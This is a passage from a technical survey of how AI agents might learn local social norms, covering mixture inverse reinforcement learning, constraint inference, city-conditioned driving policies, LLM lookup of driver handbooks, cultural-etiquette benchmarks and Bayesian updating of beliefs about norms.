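Suppose ten walkers have ten recorded encounters each. Five walkers passed on the left in nine of their encounters, and the other five did so in two. To keep the arithmetic short, this example describes each type by its probability of passing on the left instead of by a reward. The algorithm starts by guessing that half the walkers belong to a type that passes on the left 60 percent of the time and half to a type that does so 40 percent of the time. Under these guesses, a walker with nine left passes has a 96 percent probability of belonging to the 60 percent type, and a walker with two has an 8 percent probability. Refitting changes the guesses to 85 and 23 percent, and another round changes them to 90 and 20 percent, the walkers' actual rates.

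If both guesses had started at 50 percent, every walker would have belonged equally to both types, and the types would never have separated. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) sets its starting guesses by clustering the demonstrations according to their features.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their algorithm on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from a demonstrator who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm sorted the clear cases correctly and split the ambiguous ones between types.

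They also had one person act out four driving styles in a simulator, including a driver who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road and another who hit every car. They then tested learning from a new drive in the first of these styles. By that style's standards, an agent that used the clusters did better than both an agent that pooled all the data and one that learned only from the new drive. But the four styles were probably easier to tell apart than real drivers' habits, because one person was acting them out.

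To choose its actions, the agent averages the types' rewards, weighted by the probability that the current demonstrator belongs to each type. This avoids the collisions that come from averaging actions. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for passing on the side a pedestrian expects and 0 for anything else. If there is a 70 percent chance that the pedestrian keeps left, the expected reward is 0.7 for going left, 0.3 for going right, and 0 for going straight ahead, so the agent goes left. Estimating that probability in deployment is a separate problem.

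*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) presents a policy with an extra input, a hidden type, that selects which of the behaviors in the data to imitate. The policy should produce a wide range of behaviors when nobody sets this input and only one when someone does.

### A separate set of constraints for each type

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give every type the same known reward but its own constraints. Their example is that trucks and cars should keep different distances from other vehicles. The algorithm repeats four steps:

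1. **Density estimate.** Run the current policy for each type in a simulator, and train a model of how often each type takes each action in each state.
2. **Assignment.** Assign each demonstration to the type whose simulated behavior it resembles most.
3. **Constraint inference.** For each type, learn a score for how permissible each action is. Raise the scores of actions in that type's demonstrations and lower the scores of actions in its simulated runs.
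4. **Policy update.** Train each type's policy to maximize reward within its constraints, with a bonus for staying close to that type's most distinctive behavior.

The assignment step uses the whole trajectory:

$$k_i=\arg\max_k \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\log p(s,a\mid k)$$

Qiao and colleagues judge the whole trajectory because different types often behave alike for much of it. A walker who keeps left and one who keeps right may look the same until someone comes toward them.

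The researchers first tested the algorithm on four 7-by-7 grids. Three grids had two types of demonstrator and one had three, and each type had its own forbidden cells. Methods that didn't identify types recovered only one type's constraints, while the new algorithm produced paths close to those of every type.

The next experiment used four simulated robots. Each robot had two types with opposing limits on where it could go, a little like keeping left and keeping right. The demonstrators never broke these limits. The table shows how often the learned policies did, with a slash separating the two types.

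| Simulated robot | One constraint model for everyone | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

Separate constraints helped with all four robots, but two of them still broke the limits often. These results average only three training runs.

In another test, the researchers deliberately put 20 percent of the demonstrations in the wrong type during the first round, and the algorithm recovered. This shows that the algorithm can correct a bad start, but not what happens when the demonstrations stay ambiguous in every round.

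### Separate preferences and shared constraints

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* makes the opposite assumption. Its algorithm, MOCI, gives each type its own reward *rₖ* but applies one set of hard constraints *C* to everyone. The probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\sum_k \rho_k\,\frac{e^{r_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ obeys }C]$$

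This adds a sum over types to Scobee and Sastry's formula for hard constraints, and each type has its own *Zₖ*(*C*). The expectation step computes the probability that each type produced each trajectory, which the paper calls the type's "responsibility." The maximization step updates the shares and rewards as before, then searches for constraints.

The search is greedy. It lists every cell that no demonstrator visited and calculates how much more probable the data would be if that cell were forbidden. It then forbids the cell with the largest gain and repeats until the best remaining gain falls below a threshold.

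The main demonstration of MOCI used a 6 by 6 grid with forbidden water cells. Ten trajectories came from simulated "grass-lovers" and ten from "rock-lovers," shuffled together without labels. MOCI recovered the two groups' opposite preferences for grass and rock and correctly inferred that water was forbidden.

MOCI's false prohibitions on ordinary, unvisited cells result from its search method. With one type, if the model predicts that a fraction *q* of paths will cross such a cell, forbidding it raises the average log-probability of a trajectory by −ln(1 − *q*). At a threshold of 0.05, one of the values the researchers tested, the algorithm can forbid any unvisited cell that the model predicts will be on more than about 5 percent of paths. But if people cross a permitted cell on 5 percent of trips, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 recorded trips will cross it.

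With 200 trips, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000, so an unvisited cell would be much stronger evidence of a prohibition. The threshold doesn't reflect this, because it applies to the average gain per trajectory. In 50 runs at this threshold, on average, 87 percent of the cells that MOCI forbade were really forbidden.

MOCI recovered the constraints on a 5 by 5 grid with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If every cell is either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 means about six.

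Results in the paper's appendix suggest that finding types had little to do with this improvement. MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, and both varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The second type made each trajectory only about 3 percent more probable. The one-type version probably did so well because it searches the same unvisited cells as the two-type version. Both versions also learn rewards from the data, while at least one of the earlier methods has to be given a single reward, which can't be right for both grass-lovers and rock-lovers.

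### Cultures that share some prohibitions

Suppose two groups both keep off the flower beds in a park, but only group A avoids crossing a courtyard. MOCI can learn to forbid walking on the flower beds, but it can only record group A's courtyard rule as a preference, because people in group B cross the courtyard.

Qiao and colleagues' method can forbid the courtyard for group A alone, but it has to learn the flower-bed rule separately for each group. If group B supplied only 50 of 1,000 trajectories, and few people in the group had reason to cut across a flower bed, the agent might never learn that group B avoids flower beds. The same problem could be dangerous with a rule such as stopping at red lights.

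Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, show why sharing evidence across tasks is useful. In their example, a household robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing dishes. A learner that sees only one task tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, and demonstrations of other tasks show that many of those actions are allowed.

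Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using demonstrations of ten routes. The robot could walk through walls but was penalized for it. With demonstrations of one route, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the routes. Learning walls from each route separately and then combining the results also failed. Learning from all ten together recovered most of the real walls.

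Even so, the method needs labels and strong assumptions. It has to know each task's reward and which demonstrations belong to which task. It also considers only constraints that the demonstrators satisfy on every task, so it would drop the courtyard rule if some tasks came from group B. To guarantee finding the exact constraint, it needs as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 180 for a 6 by 6 grid with five actions. Each expert must also give up some reward because of the constraint. Kim and colleagues note that an agent can be safe on average with much less, as long as its new tasks resemble the old ones.

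The table shows what each method shares between types or tasks.

| Method | Shared | Separate | Given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | No reward or constraint | Rewards | Maximum number of types |
| Qiao and colleagues | Reward | Constraints | Reward and number of types |
| MOCI | Hard constraints | Rewards | Number of types |
| Kim and colleagues | Constraints | Rewards | Each task's reward and demonstrations |

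Real cultures seem to need a mixture of these assumptions. They share some prohibitions, such as running into people, and differ on others, and their members also have different preferences. One way to represent this is to split the cost for group *k* into a shared part and a local part:

$$c_k(s,a)=c_0(s,a)+d_k(s,a)$$

A penalty on the size of *dₖ* would make the learner treat a prohibition as shared unless a group's behavior suggested otherwise. The learner would then apply the flower-bed rule to a small group even if that group had not demonstrated it.

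Researchers have already used this kind of split for rewards. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, add a separate reward for each strategy to a shared task reward, and penalize large differences from the shared part. They tested the method on two simulated tasks and a real robot playing table tennis, but it requires demonstrations already grouped by strategy. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead uses prior assumptions about how closely different demonstrators or tasks are related. Dividing driving into a shared archetype and a local culture follows similar reasoning. None of the constraint-learning methods above combines shared and local constraints with types it finds itself.

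### Choosing the number of types

An engineer usually has to choose the number of types in advance. With too few, the model merges different norms, and with too many, it splits one norm into several types. Splitting can be harmless, as in the puddle experiment, where Babeş-Vroman and colleagues asked for five types and got two distinct policies and three copies. Adding types never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so a good fit doesn't show that the types are real. Testing the model on demonstrations it hasn't seen is a better check.

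*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that doesn't fix the number of types. In its standard form, each new trajectory joins an existing type with a probability proportional to that type's size, or starts a new type with a probability that depends on a setting α. When α is 1, the expected number of types under the prior is about 7.5 for 1,000 trajectories. The engineer has to choose or estimate α instead of picking the number of types, and the prior still favors types that are already large.

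### Types that reflect traffic

A mixture model finds differences in behavior, and the largest differences may be unrelated to culture. Qiao and colleagues ran a preliminary test on real German highway recordings, in which one type of car kept at least 20 meters from other cars and the other type kept at least 40. In the simulation that followed, the first type stayed more than 20 meters away and the second mostly stayed more than 40.

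This shows that the method can tell different distances apart, but it doesn't show why drivers kept them. Liu and colleagues note that a safe distance can be shorter in slow, dense traffic and should be longer in bad weather. The two types could therefore be the same drivers in different traffic. A driver who leaves 50 meters satisfies both limits, so the distance alone can't show which limit the driver follows.

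Starting with clusters could make this problem worse. If speed varies more than any other feature, the initial clusters may separate traffic jams from open roads, and the algorithm may never find a better division. An engineer can check for this by comparing several recordings of each driver to see whether drivers switch types whenever traffic slows down. If they do, the types describe traffic. If they don't, the types are more likely to describe the drivers, though they could still reflect trucks and cars instead of two cultures.

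### How small groups disappear

The expectation step multiplies how well each type fits a trajectory by that type's share of the data, so it needs stronger evidence to assign a trajectory to a small type. Suppose 5 percent of walkers keep left and 95 percent keep right, and everyone follows their own norm in 81 percent of encounters, the rate in the French corridor experiment. Even if the model has already learned both types correctly, a walker who passes on the left once has only an 18 percent probability of being a left-keeper. After three left passes in a row, the probability rises to 80 percent.

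If each trajectory contains only one encounter, the model can't discover the two types. About 22 percent of the passes are on the left, and a single type that goes left 22 percent of the time explains that equally well. With three encounters per trajectory, two types would produce about 33 trajectories with three left passes out of 1,000, while a single type would produce about 11. Among 100 trajectories, the expected numbers are about 3 and 1, which would be hard to tell apart.

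Qiao and colleagues give every type equal weight before looking at a trajectory. This protects small groups, but it also assigns more majority members to them because of occasional slips. In the same example with three encounters each, the method would assign everyone with at least two left passes to the keep-left type, but only about a third would be left-keepers. With nine encounters each, about three-quarters of those assigned to the type would be left-keepers.

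A model can also miss a small group's norm because differences within the large group affect the total fit more. Suppose an engineer allows only two types, and the data has 950 trajectories from the majority and 50 from a minority. Using the second type to separate the majority's fast and slow traffic might improve the log-probability by 0.1 per majority trajectory, or 95 in total. Using it for the minority's norm might improve the log-probability by 1.5 per minority trajectory, or 75 in total. The model would then use its second type for traffic, even though the gain per trajectory is much larger for the minority's norm.

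### Reward or constraint?

A penalty and a prohibition can fit the same demonstrations, so a learner can't tell them apart without further assumptions. Gaurav and colleagues assume that the reward is known. A method that also has to find types needs an assumption of this kind, which affects what the types mean.

Qiao and colleagues' algorithm assumes that everyone has the same reward. Given demonstrations from both the grass-lovers and the rock-lovers, it could explain the rock-lovers' detours only by inferring a rule that bars them from some of the grass. MOCI makes the opposite mistake when it treats group A's courtyard rule as a preference.

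Mistakes can also look like constraints. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if demonstrators perform poorly, their method would learn constraints that make the poor performance look optimal. A mixture model could therefore classify a group of clumsy robot operators as a separate type and assign it prohibitions that nobody follows.

Changing the rewards can help distinguish these explanations. If group A's members still avoid the courtyard when they are late for a train, a prohibition becomes more plausible. A strong enough dislike of the courtyard could still explain their behavior, so the test can only show how strong that dislike would have to be.

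### Tests on real cultural differences

None of the experiments above used demonstrations from different cultures. The closest were the ones with the German highway recordings and with the person who acted out four driving styles. The results show that these algorithms can separate types that researchers have made clearly different, often in small simulated worlds, but not that they can find cultural norms in everyday behavior.

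Researchers could test this directly with the ACME recordings from keep-left and keep-right countries. They could hide the site labels, fit a mixture model, and check whether its types matched the countries' walking conventions or only separated crowded sites from quiet ones.

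## Can location and setting tell an agent which norm applies?

A mixture model has to infer which group each demonstrator came from, but a car or robot usually records its location. An engineer can give the model this location, and perhaps the kind of place and people's roles there, so that it can learn a different behavior for each context. Machine-learning researchers call this conditioning.

### What conditioning removes

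A pooled policy chooses an action *a* from the situation *s* alone. A conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, *c*), also uses a context *c*, such as the city. Training with squared error then gives the average action in each context instead of one average for all of them. How much this helps depends on where the disagreement in the data lies:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,c]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s,c)\big]$$

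The left side is the total disagreement among people in the same situation. The first term on the right is the disagreement between contexts, which conditioning removes. The second is the disagreement within contexts, which remains.

Suppose half the data comes from a keep-left city and half from a keep-right city, and everyone passes half a meter to one side. If all walkers follow their city's convention, the second term is zero, and the robot passes half a meter to the correct side in both cities. If only 70 percent follow it, conditioning on the city removes 16 percent of the squared error, and the robot still hits people in both cities, as it did with the pooled 70/30 data.

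Conditioning therefore solves the problem only if people within each context follow the same norm. Otherwise, the data from each context is a smaller pooled dataset with the same problems.

### A driving policy that uses the city

In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a driving policy called AnyD that takes the city as an input. It also receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed and a navigation command (left, forward or right). From these inputs, it predicts where the car should be at five moments over the next 2.5 seconds.

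An image network first turns the picture into 512 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Every city has an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. An attention module compares the embedding with the image and computes a weight for each channel. It does this in three parallel "heads" and combines them:

$$F_c=\sum_{h=1}^{3}(\alpha_h z_h)\otimes F$$

*F* is the set of image channels, *zₕ* holds the channel weights from head *h*, and αₕ is the importance of that head. The symbol ⊗ multiplies each channel by its own weight. When Zhu and colleagues kept an image the same but replaced Boston's embedding with Singapore's, the attention moved from the middle and right of the image to the left. They attribute this to driving on the left in Singapore.

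A contrastive loss encourages the model to use its heads differently in different cities. For recording *i*, it is proportional to

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{same city}}e^{-\lVert\alpha_i-\alpha_p\rVert/T}}{\sum_{\text{all others }q}e^{-\lVert\alpha_i-\alpha_q\rVert/T}}$$

This loss falls when recordings from the same city use the heads in similar proportions and recordings from other cities don't. The setting *T* controls how sharply the loss responds to those differences. The loss pushes every pair of cities apart, even if people drive the same way in both. A second contrastive loss does something similar for commands, so that the path predicted for a left turn differs from the paths for going forward or turning right.

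The researchers combined three public datasets that cover ten cities in the United States and Singapore. The table shows the average distance between the predicted positions and the human driver's actual ones.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Earlier planner, no location | 1.24 m |
| Redesigned planner, no location | 1.16 m |
| City added as a plain input | 1.14 m |
| City attention module | 1.09 m |
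| City attention module and both contrastive losses | 1.05 m |

Knowing the location helped, but the module's gain of 7 centimeters was about the same as the gain from redesigning the planner. Some of the module's gain may also have little to do with how people drive, because each city's recordings come from only one of the three datasets. The city label therefore also identifies whose car and camera recorded the scene. The model used its heads in a distinctive pattern for Miami, which the researchers attributed to the city's tropical scenery.

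The results for individual cities are less favorable to AnyD. Its error was 1.12 meters in Pittsburgh and 1.03 in Singapore, compared with 1.09 and 1.01 for TCP, a baseline without location. Yet Zhu and colleagues use these two cities to illustrate local custom, with pictures of AnyD yielding to a Pittsburgh left and making a wide right turn in Singapore. TCP has a different design, so its lead of 2 or 3 centimeters doesn't show that location is useless. AnyD did better than the researchers' own planner without location, which had an error of 1.24 meters in Pittsburgh and 1.10 in Singapore.

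An average over all driving is a poor test of local custom, because few driving moments involve a custom. The largest improvement was on highways, where the error fell from 7.66 to 1.37 meters. At uncontrolled intersections, where drivers have to work out who goes first, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.72 meters. A better test of the Pittsburgh left would use only the moments when a light has just turned green and an oncoming car is waiting to turn left.

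A model can also score well in a city because it has seen the same streets before. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared models trained on an ordinary split of the data with models trained on a geographic split. For two of the models, the advantage of training on the ordinary split almost disappeared at places where no training drive had passed. A city embedding might help a model recall familiar streets, so the fairest test of AnyD would use neighborhoods missing from its training data.

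Zhu and colleagues also tested AnyD in a driving simulator, where they changed one town to left-hand traffic and gave another more aggressive drivers and pedestrians. AnyD's driving score was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the earlier planner, though that gap includes the benefit of the redesign. The researchers applied each change to a whole town, so the simulation met the condition of uniform norms by design.

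### Looking up the local driver's handbook

AnyD needs recordings from every city. LLaDA, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, introduced, needs only the local driver's handbook. It works in three steps:

1. A person or a vision model describes the scene, the current plan and anything unexpected, such as another driver honking.
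2. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them.
3. GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to revise the plan.

Suppose a self-driving car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, and drivers in the cross traffic honk. The car searches the driving handbook, finds the city's ban on turning right on red, and plans to wait instead.

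In one test, 24 people rated LLaDA's instructions for eight situations after reading the relevant law. They judged that the instructions strictly followed the law in 70.3 percent of ratings and found them very or extremely helpful in 82.8 percent. Another test found no dangerous advice in 200 examples involving stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and pedestrians. But slowing down in heavy rain is sensible everywhere, so this result is weak evidence that LLaDA adapts to local rules.

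The most direct test took a planner trained in Singapore and ran it in Boston. LLaDA reduced the planner's average error from 0.63 to 0.62 meters and its collision rate from 0.58 to 0.56 percent. These gains are tiny, perhaps because few of the three-second test scenes depended on a rule that differs between the two cities.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA is too slow to run continuously in a self-driving car. It can also help human drivers, but only if they notice a problem and ask. A tourist in a rental car who doesn't know that turning on red is illegal may never ask.

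More basically, a handbook contains laws, so it misses customs that contradict them. If a driver trying to make a Pittsburgh left honked at an oncoming car for going straight when the light turned green, LLaDA would look up who had the right of way and confirm the car's plan to go first.

Even when a rule is written down, a plan based on it can omit details. LLaDA's advice for a driver on a German highway with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind was to move right. In slow traffic, German law requires drivers in the left lane to move left to open a corridor between the lanes.

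### Newer systems that use local rules

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a related agent that searches a wider range of documents: regional laws, manuals and case precedents. Court cases might show how judges treat an unwritten practice, though usually only after it has caused a crash. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) lists delays and made-up answers as problems with this kind of retrieval.

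*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests whether models that process images and text can apply local traffic rules. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions cover street scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. The questions omit the country's name, so the model has to infer it from clues such as road signs and license plates. The accuracy of open-source models varied by tens of percentage points between countries on the same type of task, and most errors came from not knowing the local rule rather than from misreading the scene.

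Adding the relevant rule to the prompt fixed many of these errors. But accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt contained another country's rule, or when the right rule was inside a long document covering several countries. These models tended to follow whatever rule they received, so a car that can identify its country by GPS instead of guessing from license plates still needs to load the right handbook.

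Ma and colleagues also trained a model to answer without a handbook. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given the local rules. A second copy, the student, is given only the scene and learns to match the teacher's answers. The student did at least as well as the original model did with the rule in its prompt. The training still starts from a handbook of traffic rules, so the student would probably miss the Pittsburgh left too.

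### Settings and roles

Norms also differ between places in the same city and between people in the same room. A customer can sit and drink coffee in a café, but the barista on duty usually can't.

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes such situations in more detail than a city label does. Its 155,000 norms specify a setting, people's roles, personal attributes such as age, and conditions such as the time of day or the country. Annotators started from a behavior and described different circumstances that would make it expected, okay or unexpected.

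An agent can't learn such norms one factor at a time. The researchers point out that people are usually allowed to drink soda while working, and waiters are allowed to drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. A model that added the effect of being a waiter to the effect of being at work would miss this exception.

A language model trained on NormBank predicted the right category for new pairs of setting and behavior 75.4 percent of the time. But outside evaluators judged only 55 percent of a sample of the human annotations fully correct, so the categories are less reliable than the model's score might suggest. One annotator marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, probably unfamiliar with the tradition, marked it as unexpected. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, so NormBank's entries about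 other countries partly reflect what Americans believe about them.

### Can a model infer etiquette from a country's name?

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models can use a country's name to judge whether behavior is acceptable there. It contains roughly 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries. In one, set in Egypt, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer is that this is not acceptable, because leaving a little food shows appreciation for the host's generosity.

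The prompt contains the specific rule, the country plus a general value such as respect for the host, or only the country. The model labels the behavior acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In 2024, GPT-4 was right 87.6 percent of the time when the prompt included the rule, but the best models were right only 51 to 56 percent of the time when it included just the country.

Current models seem to have improved surprisingly little. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 89.5 and 92.8 percent when given the rule but 55.9 and 65.3 percent when given only the country.

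The low scores are partly an artifact of the test. In about 30 percent of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the researchers paired the story with an irrelevant rule from another part of the world. One such story is about thanking a host, but its rule is about dressing neatly. A model that sees the rule can tell that it doesn't apply, but a model that sees only a country's name can't know which rule is being tested, and Gemini got every one of these stories wrong.

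On the remaining stories, the published figures imply that Gemini was right about 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80 percent. Luna's main weakness was accepting violations, since it recognized 96 percent of them when given the rule but only 62 percent when given the country. Models also differed widely on some topics. Among the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested, one wrongly accepted the behavior in all 22 stories about giving an inappropriate gift in Latin America, while another accepted it in only one.

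So a good model can retrieve the norm that a reference work lists for a country from the country's name alone, but people there may not agree with the reference work. Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and acknowledge that it captures only the dominant narrative in each country. They also asked three graduate students from each of India, China and South Korea to judge 12 stories about their own country. The students' majority answer matched the benchmark 91.6 percent of the time, but they agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

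Other researchers now build on the same norms. For example, *Cultural Compass* (2026) used them to detect violations in chatbots' replies and reported violation rates by country. In that paper, a reply could count as a violation even if many people in the country would find it polite.

Small groups also have their own norms, which an agent can't infer from the country alone. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models adapt to the norms of a particular group chat. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 36.8 percent in the benchmark's "naive" condition to 84.2 percent in its "norm-informed" condition, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent. Some models evidently use information about a group's norms much better than others.

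### Borders, visitors and mixed neighborhoods

Traffic laws change at a border, so an agent can select the right ones using only a map and its GPS position. Following the wrong ones can be dangerous. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a car using a driving policy trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and crashed head-on.

Customs can extend beyond a city's limits, but AnyD has embeddings only for its 11 cities. An engineer would have to assign each town between them to one of those cities or collect data in the town. When Zhu and colleagues added Guangzhou, China, they had to train the model further on recordings from that city.

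Visitors cause different problems depending on the norm. Pedestrians in Tokyo expect others to keep left, so a robot there should usually keep left even if some of them are tourists. But travelers may still prefer the personal distance they are used to at home, so a robot that keeps a distance that suits most Argentinians could come too close for most Romanian tourists in Argentina.

Neighborhoods with several groups violate the uniformity condition more severely. Dividing a city into smaller areas helps only if the groups live and walk in different areas. Zhu and colleagues divided Miami into three areas by clustering GPS traces, and their model's error there fell from 1.60 to 1.11 meters. But AnyD's error in Miami was only 0.95 meters in the main results, much lower than the 1.60 meters the model started from, so it's unclear how much clustering would improve the full system. The clusters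 also separated the beach from downtown, a division that may reflect differences in roads more than differences in customs.

### Contexts with little data

Norms vary less within a more specific context, but each context has less data. If NormBank's 155,000 norms were spread evenly over 75 countries and its 129 settings, each combination would have only 16, before dividing them further by people's roles.

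In AnyD, adding heads helped less in cities with less data. Going from one head to three reduced the average error from 1.09 to 0.98 meters in cities with more than 10,000 images, but only from 1.27 to 1.22 meters in the others. With five heads, the error in the cities with less data was slightly higher than with one.

A common remedy is to combine a context's own average with the overall average:

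$$\hat\mu_c=\lambda_c\,\bar{x}_c+(1-\lambda_c)\,\bar{x},\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{n_c}{n_c+\sigma_p^2/\sigma_c^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of people observed in the context, σₚ is the standard deviation among people within a context, and σ꜀ is the standard deviation among the contexts' averages. In the personal-distance survey, σₚ was 28.7 centimeters in Croatia, and a σ꜀ of about 14 centimeters would fit the range of national averages. The average answer of four people in a new country would then get about half the weight, and that of 40 people would get 90 percent.

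Blending works for distances, but blending the two conventions for passing sides could again steer the robot toward the person. For passing sides, the agent should estimate which convention the town follows, which takes only a few independent observations.

### Place or inferred identity

An agent could also guess a person's background from their name, accent or appearance and apply that group's norms. This seems to solve the problem of visitors, since the robot in Argentina could give more room to people it took for Romanians.

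But even knowing a person's nationality for certain would help little. Based on the two standard deviations above, country explains only about a fifth of the variation in preferred distance. Nationality guessed from a person's face would explain even less, because some guesses would be wrong.

If a robot chose its distance from each visitor by how they look, its mistakes would also affect particular people. A visitor it keeps farther away from than others may reasonably see that as discrimination, even if the robot's statistics are accurate. When a robot instead uses the wrong setting for a whole building, it treats everyone there the same, and the manager can correct it.

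In a city where ethnic groups live apart, a neighborhood label can stand in for ethnicity, so a robot that treats two neighborhoods differently may end up treating two ethnic groups differently. Roles are often safer to use than location, because a waiter's uniform gives a direct reason to expect certain behavior. But about a quarter of NormBank's norms depend on country or on personal characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or religion. Some of these norms are hard to object to, such as rules about children and alcohol, but others may only record a stereotype.

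An agent that chooses norms by country can end up treating a person as the average of that country. Rao and colleagues worry that representing culture as a fixed variable may perpetuate stereotypes. They add that if a system adapts too much, it may seem to be mimicking people to win their trust, and it could reinforce divisions between groups with a history of conflict.

One reply is that an agent still follows somebody's norm when it doesn't adapt. A chatbot that ignores taarof because it defaults to Anglophone etiquette treats an Iranian user as an average American, which is no more respectful of the individual than adapting would be.

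Rao and colleagues propose letting people state their norms or opt out of adaptation, instead of having the system impose a norm on them. The local norm could then be a default that anyone can override. This is practical for a chatbot, since a user can say in one sentence how formal it should be. But few pedestrians will stop to tell a delivery robot how much room they want, so the robot would have to learn this from how they react.

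## Can a deployed agent learn the norms of the people around it?

An agent that learns after deployment can start with a guess about local norms, perhaps based on its location, and correct it by watching people. It can learn which side of a walkway people keep to from a few passersby. Prohibitions take longer to learn because the evidence for them is mostly what people don't do.

### Updating a belief about a norm

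Suppose a delivery robot arrives in a new town with a 30 percent belief that people keep right and a 70 percent belief that they keep left. If people keep to the local side 95 percent of the time, a pass on the right is 19 times as likely in a keep-right town as in a keep-left one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds by 19 for each such pass. After three people pass on the right, the odds are

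$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{left}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^3\approx 2{,}940$$

The belief in keep-right is now above 99.9 percent. If people followed the convention only 81 percent of the time, as in the French corridor experiment, that belief would be 97 percent.

This calculation assumes that the passes are independent and that the town has a convention. If the town had none, all three passes would be on the right by chance one time in eight, so seeing them favors keep-right over no convention by only about 7 to 1.

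Suppose the robot must infer whether people may cross a courtyard. If crossing is allowed, they do so on 20 percent of trips. The chance of seeing no crossings in ten trips is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, compared with close to 100 percent if crossing is forbidden. Ten trips without a crossing raise the odds of a prohibition only about ninefold. It would take about 40 such trips to match the evidence from the three passes.

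A sanction, such as a scolding, can be much stronger evidence. Suppose people scold half of those who cross a forbidden courtyard and 1 percent of those who cross a permitted one. If the robot crosses and someone scolds it, the odds of a prohibition rise fiftyfold. Seeing someone else cross and get scolded is weaker evidence, because the crossing itself suggests that crossing is allowed. If people cross forbidden courtyards on 1 percent of trips and permitted ones on 20 percent, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.5. Still, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasizes that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction can learn the norm from it.

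### Inferring rules from a list of candidates

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to 68 candidate rules. Their setting is a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents, each with its own reward. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some candidate rules are prohibitions, such as not entering a cell with apples on someone else's land. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

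The learner assumes that all the other agents know and follow the same rules while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate rule ν, it works out how they would act if ν were the only rule, then compares this with what they did:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\propto P_t(\nu)\,\pi(a\mid s,\nu),\qquad \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the long-run value of action *a* in state *s* under the rule. Suppose entering a neighbor's orchard is worth 3, staying out is worth 1, and a prohibition would lower the value of entering by 3. Under this formula, an agent stays out 12 percent of the time without the rule and 73 percent with it, so seeing it stay out once raises the odds that the rule exists sixfold. If the trees were bare and entering were worth −2, the same observation would raise the odds by only 5 percent.

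In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules for 300 steps. It learned 83 percent of the rules on average, while earlier methods without this kind of planning needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were ones the others followed, which implies about nine false rules alongside four true ones. That share was 47 percent a quarter of the way through, so after that the newcomer picked up false rules faster than true ones.

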